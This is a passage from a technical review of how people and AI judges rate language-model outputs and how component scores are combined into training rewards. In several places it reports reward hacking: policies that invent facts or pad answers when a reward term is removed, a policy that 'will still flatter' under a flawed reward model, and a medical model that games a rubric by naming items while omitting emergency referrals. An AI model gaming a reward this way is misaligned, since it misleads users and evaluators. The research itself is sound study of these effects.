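*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well people judge separate aspects of ordinary outputs. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, descriptions of products and answers to how-to questions. The 900 outputs came from four language models and the datasets' own reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, self-contradiction, irrelevance, repetition or refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

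The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted overall scores from the errors. Refusals lowered the scores most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less, so an overall preference is a weak signal of whether an answer is true. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in less than 1% of outputs, too rarely to show what raters think of them.

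Asking raters about factuality directly would avoid this problem if they could judge it well. To measure agreement, the researchers collected five extra annotations on each of 200 pairs and calculated Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal, which raters can spot without the effort of checking facts.

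In another test, one of the two outputs in some pairs was the same model's answer to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but it should be no more likely to contain false statements or contradict itself. Annotators correctly marked these mismatched answers as less relevant and did not mark them as more repetitive. However, they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though the instructions said that a correct but irrelevant answer should pass on factuality. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed an overall impression first and let it influence their other judgments. Some annotators may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean a wrong answer to the prompt on the screen.

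For a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to answer in an assertive, cautious, complex or simple style, or no such instruction. This produced 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 of them carefully themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were:

| Style of answer | Share with errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with errors, according to the researchers |
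|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers (2.2%), the style in which the researchers found the most (24.6%). Chance can't explain that gap. The researchers' own ordering of the styles is uncertain, though, because they were not blind to their hypothesis and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% comes down to two or three answers if they divided the 300 answers evenly among the five styles.

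In the experiment, the cautious answers differed from the others in content as well as wording. They tended to be shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. A cleaner version would use minimal pairs: take answers with known errors, change only how confidently they are worded, and count how many errors people catch in each version.

Asking raters about aspects can also change their overall preference. Some annotators in the study checked for errors before giving an overall score, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than did the scores of people who had not seen the error list. A researcher who wants both per-aspect judgements and natural overall preferences should therefore collect them from different people.

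### The halo effect

In the halo effect, an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. Elangovan and colleagues apply the idea to fluent text. People tend to accept statements that are easy to read, so raters can judge a well-written answer to be more accurate than it is. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine used subjective rating scales to measure whether outputs were factually correct or complete.

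In the running example, a halo could reverse the result. Suppose Rater 1 is asked only about the method, but a share $h$ of the value of everything else spills into the judgement. A's method is better by 1.0, while B's warmth and example are together worth 1.4, so the method appears to differ by:

$$1.0 - 1.4h$$

With $h = 0.5$, A's lead on method shrinks to 0.3. Once $h$ exceeds about 0.7, the rater favours the wrong method. More votes would not correct this mistake. A minimal pair avoids it because the two outputs differ only in method.

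A halo is hard to measure because good qualities really do go together. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, people perceived answers with lists and headings as more helpful, and longer answers as more factual and informative. Longer answers may well contain more information. Across the study's 21 models, average ratings on seven perceived qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92, so the models that people thought were safer were usually the ones they thought were more creative and factual.

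Yet raters evidently distinguish some qualities, even if they also mix them up. People who placed a relatively high priority on a quality gave better ratings to models that others perceived as strong on that quality. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with a different quality, the average association fell from 0.93 to −0.06.

A better test removes the genuine correlation first. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI models graded 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the competency's difficulty. The correlation between the prediction errors measures the halo. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 among the graders. The correlations between their raw scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, so treating those as halo would have greatly overstated it.

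Sunkavalli's comparison of the AI graders with trained people, which was planned in advance, at first seemed to show a larger halo in the AI models. But the people had graded different essays, in English and on different traits. When the AI models graded the same English essays on the same traits, they showed a smaller halo than the people did. Their median was 0.19 in one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 in the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. The human figures depended heavily on the method of calculation, since a statistical model fitted to the human scores alone had put them between 0 and 0.26. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and the AI graders, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4, are no longer the strongest available.

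Asking for each competency in a separate request reduced the halo in five of the six cheaper models tested, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The equivalent with human graders is to have a different person judge each aspect. This prevents one score from influencing the next, but every grader still reads the whole essay, so a pleasant style can raise each score independently.

### Splitting answers into claims

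Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a text into single facts before anyone judges its accuracy, so that smooth prose influences the judgment less. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that does this for preference comparisons. GPT-4 divides each of two answers into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface shows claims less relevant to the question in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The original answers remain visible.

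Shi and colleagues asked 160 people, recruited online, to choose the more helpful answer in each of ten pairs, five shown with DxHF and five in an ordinary side-by-side display. Participants chose correctly 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, but took an average of 18 seconds longer per judgement with DxHF. Among the 138 participants who expressed less certainty, the gain was 6.4 points. In a simulation with AI raters, splitting the answers also helped when the raters' choices were quite random, and the benefit levelled off as their choices became more consistent.

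However, a choice counted as "correct" if it matched the overall preference of an earlier rater, who had picked the more helpful of two responses in a public dataset. If that rater had chosen a warm answer with a wrong method, a participant who noticed the mistake and chose the other answer would have lost a point. The higher score therefore means that DxHF brought participants closer to other people's overall preferences, but not necessarily that they judged the claims better. The researchers also removed pairs that differed greatly in length and questions that required specialist knowledge, leaving only ten pairs. This excluded many of the cases in which superficial qualities are most likely to mislead.

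Participants still made one overall choice per pair, and they had several aids at once. In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the lines between claims and 63.0% without the grey shading. Each version received 108 judgements, so the full interface produced one more correct judgement than the version without lines and four more than the version without shading. No version showed the claims without either aid, so the study can't separate the benefit of splitting the text into claims from the benefit of having a model highlight what matters.

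Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the design is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. In answer B, for example, "Good question!" contains no claim, so the list would probably omit B's warmth. "Add the 20% back on" and "That gives $48" would become separate entries, and a reader might not notice that the second depends on the first. One participant warned that people who study the claims may never read the whole text. Splitting works best for statements that readers can check independently, whereas a minimal pair can also test tone, because the rater reads two complete answers.

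### When whole comparisons do better

Separate judgements can also lose information that an overall comparison retains. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers evaluate model-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at one of three quality levels, so they knew the intended order. On some tasks, each lawyer scored the documents one at a time against a detailed list of criteria written by legal experts, and on others they compared whole documents in pairs.

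The comparisons put the better document first 66.9% of the time, while the scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. After the researchers pooled the judgements on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for scores. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for scoring one document. The scores did poorly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions a deadline, for instance, a good memo and a mediocre one can both meet it.

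This design strongly favours whole comparisons. Within each document, the prompts set six qualities, including precision, completeness and clarity of reasoning, to the same level, so no document was meant to be better than another on one quality and worse on a different one. This is the situation in the last row of the noise table, where comparing everything at once works very well. Better documents were also usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. This need not be a bias, because thorough documents take more space, but the lawyers may have ranked the documents in the intended order partly by favouring the longer one.

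The study also changed two things at once, because the lawyers who used criteria scored each document alone instead of comparing two. People are often better at comparing two things than at scoring one. A minimal pair isolates a component but keeps the comparison, so the lawyers' difficulty with criteria doesn't show that they would struggle with minimal pairs.

Comparisons of whole options can be combined with judgements about single factors. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked people to choose between two options, then showed them a few statements about what the choice seemed to reveal, such as that the person likes emotionally rich films. Participants could confirm, remove or change these statements. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, using the corrections could improve predictions of choices the model had not been given.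 People's reports about single factors therefore carry some information beyond their choices.

Raters' explanations of their choices are more reliable about what they perceived than about what caused their preference. Chen and colleagues found that when people gave factuality or helpfulness as a reason for choosing an answer, the reason closely followed how factual or helpful they had found it but was only weakly related to measurable features of the text. A rater who preferred an answer because it was long may sincerely report that it was informative.

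### What agreement figures can show

Developers often check per-aspect annotation by measuring how well raters agree. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured agreement on samples from several public datasets where people rate separate qualities. They used weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For human agreement, they compared each rater with the average of the others. They also tested four AI judges: three inexpensive current language models and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text.

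| Material rated | People with one another | AI judges with one another | AI judges with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies in conversations on set topics | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Replies in conversations with personas | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

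Human agreement is modest throughout, even though each question names the quality to judge. A single per-aspect rating is therefore noisy, and researchers need several raters for each output. Evaluators of machine translation often ask people to mark the exact words that are wrong, which adds another source of disagreement. If two people notice the mistake in answer B, one could mark "Add the 20% back on" and the other "$48".

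Agreement figures from different studies can't be compared directly, because the choice of statistic makes a large difference when errors are rare. Two annotators who each flagged a random 4% of answers would agree on 92% of them, nearly always because neither flagged anything. Their unweighted Cohen's kappa would be 0, but their Gwet's AC1 would be 0.92. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, only about 2% of the outputs counted as refusals after the researchers had combined the annotations. The high agreement on refusals (0.94) may therefore be partly due to their rarity, as well as to how easy they are to spot.

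Agreement also differs from validity, which is whether a judgement measures what it is supposed to. Yang and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they all respond to the same surface feature. The crowdworkers who read assertive answers could have agreed almost perfectly because they all missed the same errors.

The AI judges have the same problem. In every row of the table, they agree more with one another than with the human labels. When Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. So a panel of such judges can look reliable even when its members make the same mistakes. These conclusions held whether the language models were asked about one criterion at a time or all of them together, so asking separate questions doesn't guarantee accurate answers.

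Matching human labels isn't conclusive either. For the long answers to questions, Rao and Callison-Burch tried a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. It matched 68.1% of the human labels, and none of the AI judges had a significantly different match rate. On HelpSteer2, another dataset of rated assistant replies, giving every reply the same ratings matched 60% of the labels, more than any of the four judges did.

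The scores from Sunkavalli's graders all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but the graders' averages differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Repeating a request made a grader's score more stable without making it accurate. Minimal pairs avoid part of this problem, because a grader who is 100 points too harsh on both versions still gets the difference between them right. They don't help if the grader is harsher on good essays than on weak ones, as Sunkavalli found on some sets of essays.

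A rater who lacks the relevant knowledge can also misjudge a minimal pair. A student who doesn't know how to reverse a discount may see that two answers differ only in their method and still choose the wrong one. People also sometimes prefer what serves them less well. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. Votes on a perfect minimal pair of menus would still have given the two-level design positive credit.

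Researchers can test the validity of ratings on components whose quality they already know. For example, they could plant a wrong method in half of a set of worked solutions, then make the tone warm in half of the correct solutions and half of the flawed ones, and curt in the rest. Some raters would judge the method of each solution, and others would compare minimal pairs that differ only in the method. If the first group rated the method as more correct in warm solutions than in curt ones, the researchers could measure this halo effect and see how much of it the minimal pairs remove. No published experiment appears to have compared the two approaches this way.

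## Reward models made of separate component scores

To train a language model on separate judgements of an answer's components, a developer must first turn them into a reward. A factorized reward does this by combining a score for each component, and the components can be divided by place or by quality. Splitting by place gives each stretch of text its own reward, so "Good question!" and "Add the 20% back on" in answer B can earn different amounts. Without a split by quality, though, a low reward doesn't show whether a sentence was false or rude. Splitting by quality gives an answer several scores, such as one for correctness and one for warmth. Unless the answer is also split by place, a low correctness score doesn't show where the error is.

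### A reward for each segment and each kind of error

Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits the reward both ways. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Annotators read ordinary model outputs, with no hybrids, and mark three kinds of error. A separate reward model then learns to detect each kind:

| Kind of error | Text that gets one score | Weight |
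|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, up to a comma or semicolon | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

The policy receives each score at the last token of the segment it belongs to. The reward for token $t$ is:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

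$k$ runs over the $K$ kinds of error and $j$ over the $L_k$ segments that reward model $R_k$ scores. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ is 1 if token $t$ is the last in segment $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight on $R_k$'s scores. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it. The relevance and factuality models return +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error, so after weighting, a false sentence lowers the reward by 0.5.

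Reinforcement learning credits a token with the rewards that come after it. A penalty at the end of one sentence can therefore count against earlier sentences but not later ones.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The sample answer first falsely claims that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness. The negative score is correctly assigned to the sentence with the mistake, but the total is +0.9 even though the answer gets the question wrong.

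Adding up segment scores can also reward padding an answer with true statements. A correct but irrelevant sentence without commas earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 before the drift penalty.

The first experiment split the reward only by position in the text. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Their reward model was Perspective, an existing detector that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity of the text with that sentence included. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the two policies' total rewards differ only by a constant and the experiment tests only the timing of the reward.

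With sentence-level rewards, toxicity fell to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward and 0.192 for GPT-2 without this training. Each figure is the score of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over the prompts. The text also stayed closer to GPT-2's original fluency. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so the result shows that sentence-level rewards helped training lower this score, not that people would find the text less toxic.

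The second experiment used all three kinds of error. T5-large, another early model, answered factual questions using supplied passages. The same annotators also compared whole answers, and the researchers trained a standard reward model on those comparisons. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question.

People then compared the two trained policies on 200 test questions. They rated the fine-grained policy's answer better overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap. The fine-grained policy had a clearer lead on completeness, with 39 wins to 19. It also made fewer errors of fact and relevance, while the policy trained on overall preferences made more relevance errors than the model it started from. Both GPT-2 and T5-large are very small by current standards, so the sizes of these effects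 may not carry over to larger models.

The standard reward model predicted the preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs. The component models were right 69.6% of the time for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. These figures come from different tasks. The relevance and factuality models decide whether one segment contains an error, and if errors are rare, a model could do well by always answering "no error". The completeness model compares pairs of answers, like the standard model, but its pairs came from annotations of missing information. The figures are consistent with components being easier to judge than whole answers, but they don't measure how much easier.

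### What each score contributed

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with one of the three reward models removed, then scored the answers with all three:

| Reward models used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
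| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments that the reward models classified as error-free. Completeness has its own scale.

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which raised completeness and nearly doubled answer length. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. Removing the completeness model had a milder effect, leaving the answers concise and mostly factual but less informative.

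Removing any one component changed all three scores, because the policy can't adjust one quality of its answers while keeping the others fixed. Even a small change in a component's weight had this effect. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the average answer length from 110 to 75 and the share of sentences classified as factually correct from 86% to 76%. Developers can use these weights to tune a model's style, but they have to train a policy to find out what a given set produces.

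### A score for each quality

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, split the reward by quality only. They prompted a language model to score each answer on 13 features, such as relevance, factuality, readability and whether it had enough detail, and added length as a fourteenth. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted overall preferences:

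$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c\,\big[\,r_c(x,y_1) - r_c(x,y_2)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $r_c$ is the score for feature $c$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an additive reward. The preference data are needed only to fit the 14 weights, because the prompted model can already detect the features.

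To test the method, the researchers had a small model write 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. Claude 2 then compared this pick with a random answer from the same 16. The standard reward model was a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5-XL, the smaller of the two models that supplied feature scores:

| Reward model | Win rate, assistant conversations | Win rate, forum questions |
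|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Compositional, scores from Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Compositional, scores from GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |

The first two rows use the same underlying model and preference data, so they give the fairest comparison. The compositional version did much better on assistant conversations, but its lead on forum questions was smaller than the standard errors of about four points. Some of the further gain with GPT-3.5 presumably came from using a stronger model.

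A compositional model has few weights to fit, so it is also less sensitive to chance patterns in its training data. Go and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on separate halves of the data and used one model from each pair to pick the best of up to 256 answers. As the number of candidates grew, the two models' scores for the chosen answers moved further apart when the models were standard, but stayed much closer when they were compositional.

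The weights are easy to read, but they don't measure credit. With GPT-3.5, the largest weights went to helpfulness (0.246), enough detail (0.235) and factuality (0.187). Helpfulness is close to the overall judgement that the method is supposed to break up. Correcting a false claim would probably raise an answer's helpfulness score as well as its factuality score, so 0.187 would understate the correction's effect on the total score. And because the pairs were ordinary answers, the combined weight of features that usually occur together can be split among them in more than one way. A researcher could score a minimal pair that differs only in factuality and measure the change in the total.

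### Dividing one score among parts of a text

A developer who already has a standard reward model can divide its score among the parts of an answer without collecting new annotations. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the text into units (tokens, phrases or sentences) and uses the reward model to score versions of the answer that contain only some of them. It then gives each unit its Shapley value, which is the average change in score when that unit is added to different subsets of the others. The policy receives this credit at the unit's last token.

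In one example, a model continues a film review by describing scenes as disturbing to sit through but part of a deeply powerful and moving story. The whole continuation earns a reward of 10.0. SCAR gives 4.0 of this to "moving" and negative credit to some of the words about the disturbing scenes. A rival method divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, which are never negative, so it can't give negative credit.

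SCAR comes with a guarantee about the best policy. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the reward arrives early. Writing $\phi_i$ for the credit of unit $i$, the total for a complete answer, apart from the drift penalty, is:

$$\alpha \sum_i \phi_i + (1-\alpha)\,r(x,y) = \alpha\, r(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,r(x,y) = r(x,y)$$

The first step holds because Shapley values add up to the full score, so every answer gets the same total reward as before and the best policy stays the same. This is true of any method whose shares add up to the full score, including one that gives every token an equal share. It also means that SCAR doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, so if the reward model scores flattery too highly, the best policy under SCAR will still flatter.

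The division can still affect how far a policy gets in a limited amount of training. Cao and colleagues tested SCAR against three other ways of delivering the reward on three tasks, using each task's own reward model to score the results. SCAR scored higher than the attention-based method on every task, and it also beat the other two:

| Task | One reward at the end | Equal share for every token | SCAR |
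|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The differences were smaller with independent AI judges, which chose SCAR's summaries over those from standard training 61.2% of the time and its answers to instructions 56.3% of the time.

Exact Shapley values for 20 units would require about a million scores. SCAR instead groups the units by grammatical structure and computes Owen values, a variant that treats other groups as blocks, so the number of scores grows only with the square of the number of units. For summaries, using phrases instead of tokens cut the compute for 1,000 training steps from 48 GPU hours to 7, with similar results.

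The main objection to SCAR is that it scores partial texts, with empty spaces in place of the missing units, using a reward model that learned from complete answers. If SCAR blanks out the method in answer B, the text reads "Good question! That gives $48", followed by the part about the coat. The score may fall because the text no longer makes sense, and SCAR would then credit the incorrect method for the difference. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) criticises earlier methods because the partial texts they score lie outside the reward model's training distribution. Zhang also co-wrote the SCAR paper, and the 2025 document describes filling the gaps with spaces, so the criticism seems to apply to SCAR as well. Cao and colleagues list the assumption that reward models can score partial texts meaningfully among SCAR's limitations.

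Even if the reward model scored partial texts perfectly, SCAR would still compare a unit with a gap, whereas a hybrid compares it with an alternative. Suppose a reward model gives B 1.4 points, B with a blank for its method 0.9, and B with the correct method 2.4. The wrong method is worth +0.5 compared with the gap but −1.0 compared with the correct method. A student would benefit more from a policy trained on the second number. Cao and colleagues suggest a more principled version of SCAR that would keep the chosen units and have the policy write the rest anew. The resulting texts would read like real answers, but each would have to be generated as well as scored.

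### Changing the criteria and keeping the output

*CoRT*, published in July 2026, assigns credit within an answer without altering its text. It is for training with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a judge checks one by one. In GRPO, a common form of this training, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, even if a single sentence decided whether the answer met a criterion.

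CoRT computes how probable each token of the finished answer is under two prompts, one that includes the criteria and one that leaves them out:

$$c_t = \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, \text{criteria}, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Suppose the rubric asks for a worked example. The first word of the coat calculation might have a probability of 0.6 with the criteria and 0.1 without them, which gives a contrast of 1.8. A word that is equally probable under both prompts has a contrast of zero. CoRT turns the contrasts into bounded weights and uses them to redistribute the advantage among the tokens. Across several models and types of reward, this improved results by an average of 4.4 percentage points over GRPO with the same advantage for every token.

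SCAR scores altered versions of the output with the same scoring rule, whereas CoRT changes the criteria and leaves the output intact, so it never has to score a broken text. CoRT also needs only one extra pass through the policy. However, its contrast measures how much a token depends on the criteria, not whether the token helped to satisfy them. A worked example with an arithmetic error could depend on the criteria just as strongly as a correct one.

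*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) addresses the same problem by training a separate model to identify the tokens relevant to each criterion. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) applies a similar replay to agents that work over several turns. The policy writes rubrics from a group of attempts at the same task, and the replay then compares the probabilities of the policy's original tokens with and without those rubrics.

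### Rules for combining scores

Once a judge has scored each criterion, a developer still has to turn the scores into one reward. The choice of rule can reverse the order of answers A and B. Suppose a rubric asks for a correct method, a warm tone and a worked example, with Rater 1's values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 as weights:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Weighted sum, but zero if the method is wrong | 1.0 | 0 |
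| One point if all criteria hold, otherwise zero | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is right for Rater 1, whose values are additive. The second rule suits a rater whose values interact, so that warmth counts only in a correct answer. The third rule doesn't reward either answer over the other, and if every answer in a GRPO group scores zero, the policy learns nothing from that group. Hybrids could help a developer choose among these rules by showing whether raters value warmth in a wrong answer.

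Weighted sums are the most common choice in rubric-based training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how they can fail when some criteria matter much more than others. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria written for each question. Its score on criteria of this kind, which they call coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

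The researchers could see the cause before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing changed it by about one point. A policy could therefore omit the most important recommendation and still gain reward by naming another relevant item.

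They then trained further models with different rules:

| Rule | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
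| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum, the all-must-hold groups and the overall score used the same criteria, so the rule for combining them accounts for the difference. Grouping works because a criterion is worth little when the rest of its group fails. If two other criteria in a group each hold half the time, independently, satisfying the third adds only a quarter of the group's weight on average.

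No rule restored the model's original score on the physicians' criteria, partly because the reward still added up across groups and so favoured longer answers. With the weighted sum, performance on held-out criteria fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose in writing.

A developer can also make only the most important criteria compulsory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 out of 1, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. The other criteria then affect the reward only if the answer passes these checks. The risk is that if the judge wrongly fails an answer on one essential criterion, the whole reward becomes zero.

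Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a softer rule to limit such mistakes. A language model first works out which criteria depend on which others. The adjusted score for criterion $i$ is then:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer meets criterion $i$, $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that $i$ keeps if criterion $j$ fails. Suppose the judge gives a worked example 0.9 and the method it depends on 0.3. For a strong dependency, $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the example's score becomes 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A plain sum would count the example as 0.9, and a strict threshold at 0.5 would count it as 0.

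Lv and colleagues compared the three rules on health, writing and legal tasks. With one seven-billion-parameter model, average scores were 72.6 for soft gating, 66.4 for the plain sum and 64.0 for strict gating, and the ranking was the same with a second model. Strict gating did worse than the sum here, although requiring whole groups of criteria to be met had helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. One possible reason is that Lv and colleagues gated scores the judge had already assigned separately, so an error on one criterion could affect others. In the other study, the judge gave a single verdict on each group. The tasks and tests also differed, so the two studies don't settle when strict rules help.

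### Equal weights and unequal influence

Criteria with equal weights can still differ in influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define the reward gain $\Delta_k$ of criterion $k$ as the judge's average score for answers that really meet it minus the average for answers that don't. A criterion with weight $w_k$ influences the average reward in proportion to $w_k\Delta_k$. Suppose the gain is 20 for including a worked example, which the judge recognises easily, and 10 for using the correct method, which the judge is less certain about. With equal weights, an answer with only the example would usually beat one with only the correct method.

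Rescaling the scores so that all gains are equal doesn't always help. Fan and colleagues tried this using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They measured the share of groups of answers that the reward ranked correctly, meaning that an answer that met more criteria always scored higher. On one dataset, rescaling lowered this share from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that the score for a criterion with a small gain has to be multiplied by a large number, which also magnifies the judge's errors.

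Converting the scores to yes or no before adding them up did much worse, at 31.4%, because it produced many ties. Fan and colleagues got the best results by keeping the continuous scores but limiting how much any one criterion could separate two answers. Their test uses the number of criteria met as the true measure of quality, so it can't show whether some criteria should count for more than others.

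### When counting criteria goes in circles

Instead of adding scores, a judge could compare two answers on each criterion and choose the one that wins on more of them. This avoids the problem of different scales, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose three answers have the following scores:

| Answer | Correctness | Warmth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

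X beats Y on correctness and warmth, Y beats Z on correctness and clarity, and Z beats X on warmth and clarity. Each answer loses to another by two criteria to one, even though the judge is consistent on each criterion. No reward model can represent these results, because that would require $r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X)$. Adding the scores avoids the cycle and gives all three answers a total of 6. With unequal weights, one answer would usually come first.

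Cycles also occur when the judge is inconsistent on a single criterion. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare answers to 100 prompts, either on a whole checklist at once or one item at a time. Cycles were less common with single items but still occurred.

Their training method, PROSPER, doesn't try to rank all answers. For each prompt, it finds the criterion on which the policy does worst against a strong opponent and improves the policy on that. The opponent is a version of the starting model that shifts towards answers the policy has trouble beating. The researchers compared PROSPER with a weighted sum and with a version that made one overall judgement on the checklist:

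| Training method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum of checklist scores | 42.5 | 17.2 |
| One overall judgement on the checklist | 44.2 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 |

Both tests use an AI judge to compare chatbot answers. Separate judgements helped on Arena-Hard but made little difference on AlpacaEval. The weighted sum came last among the trained models on both tests. The rule for combining scores may not be the only cause, because the weighted-sum method scored answers one at a time, while the other two methods compared them in pairs.

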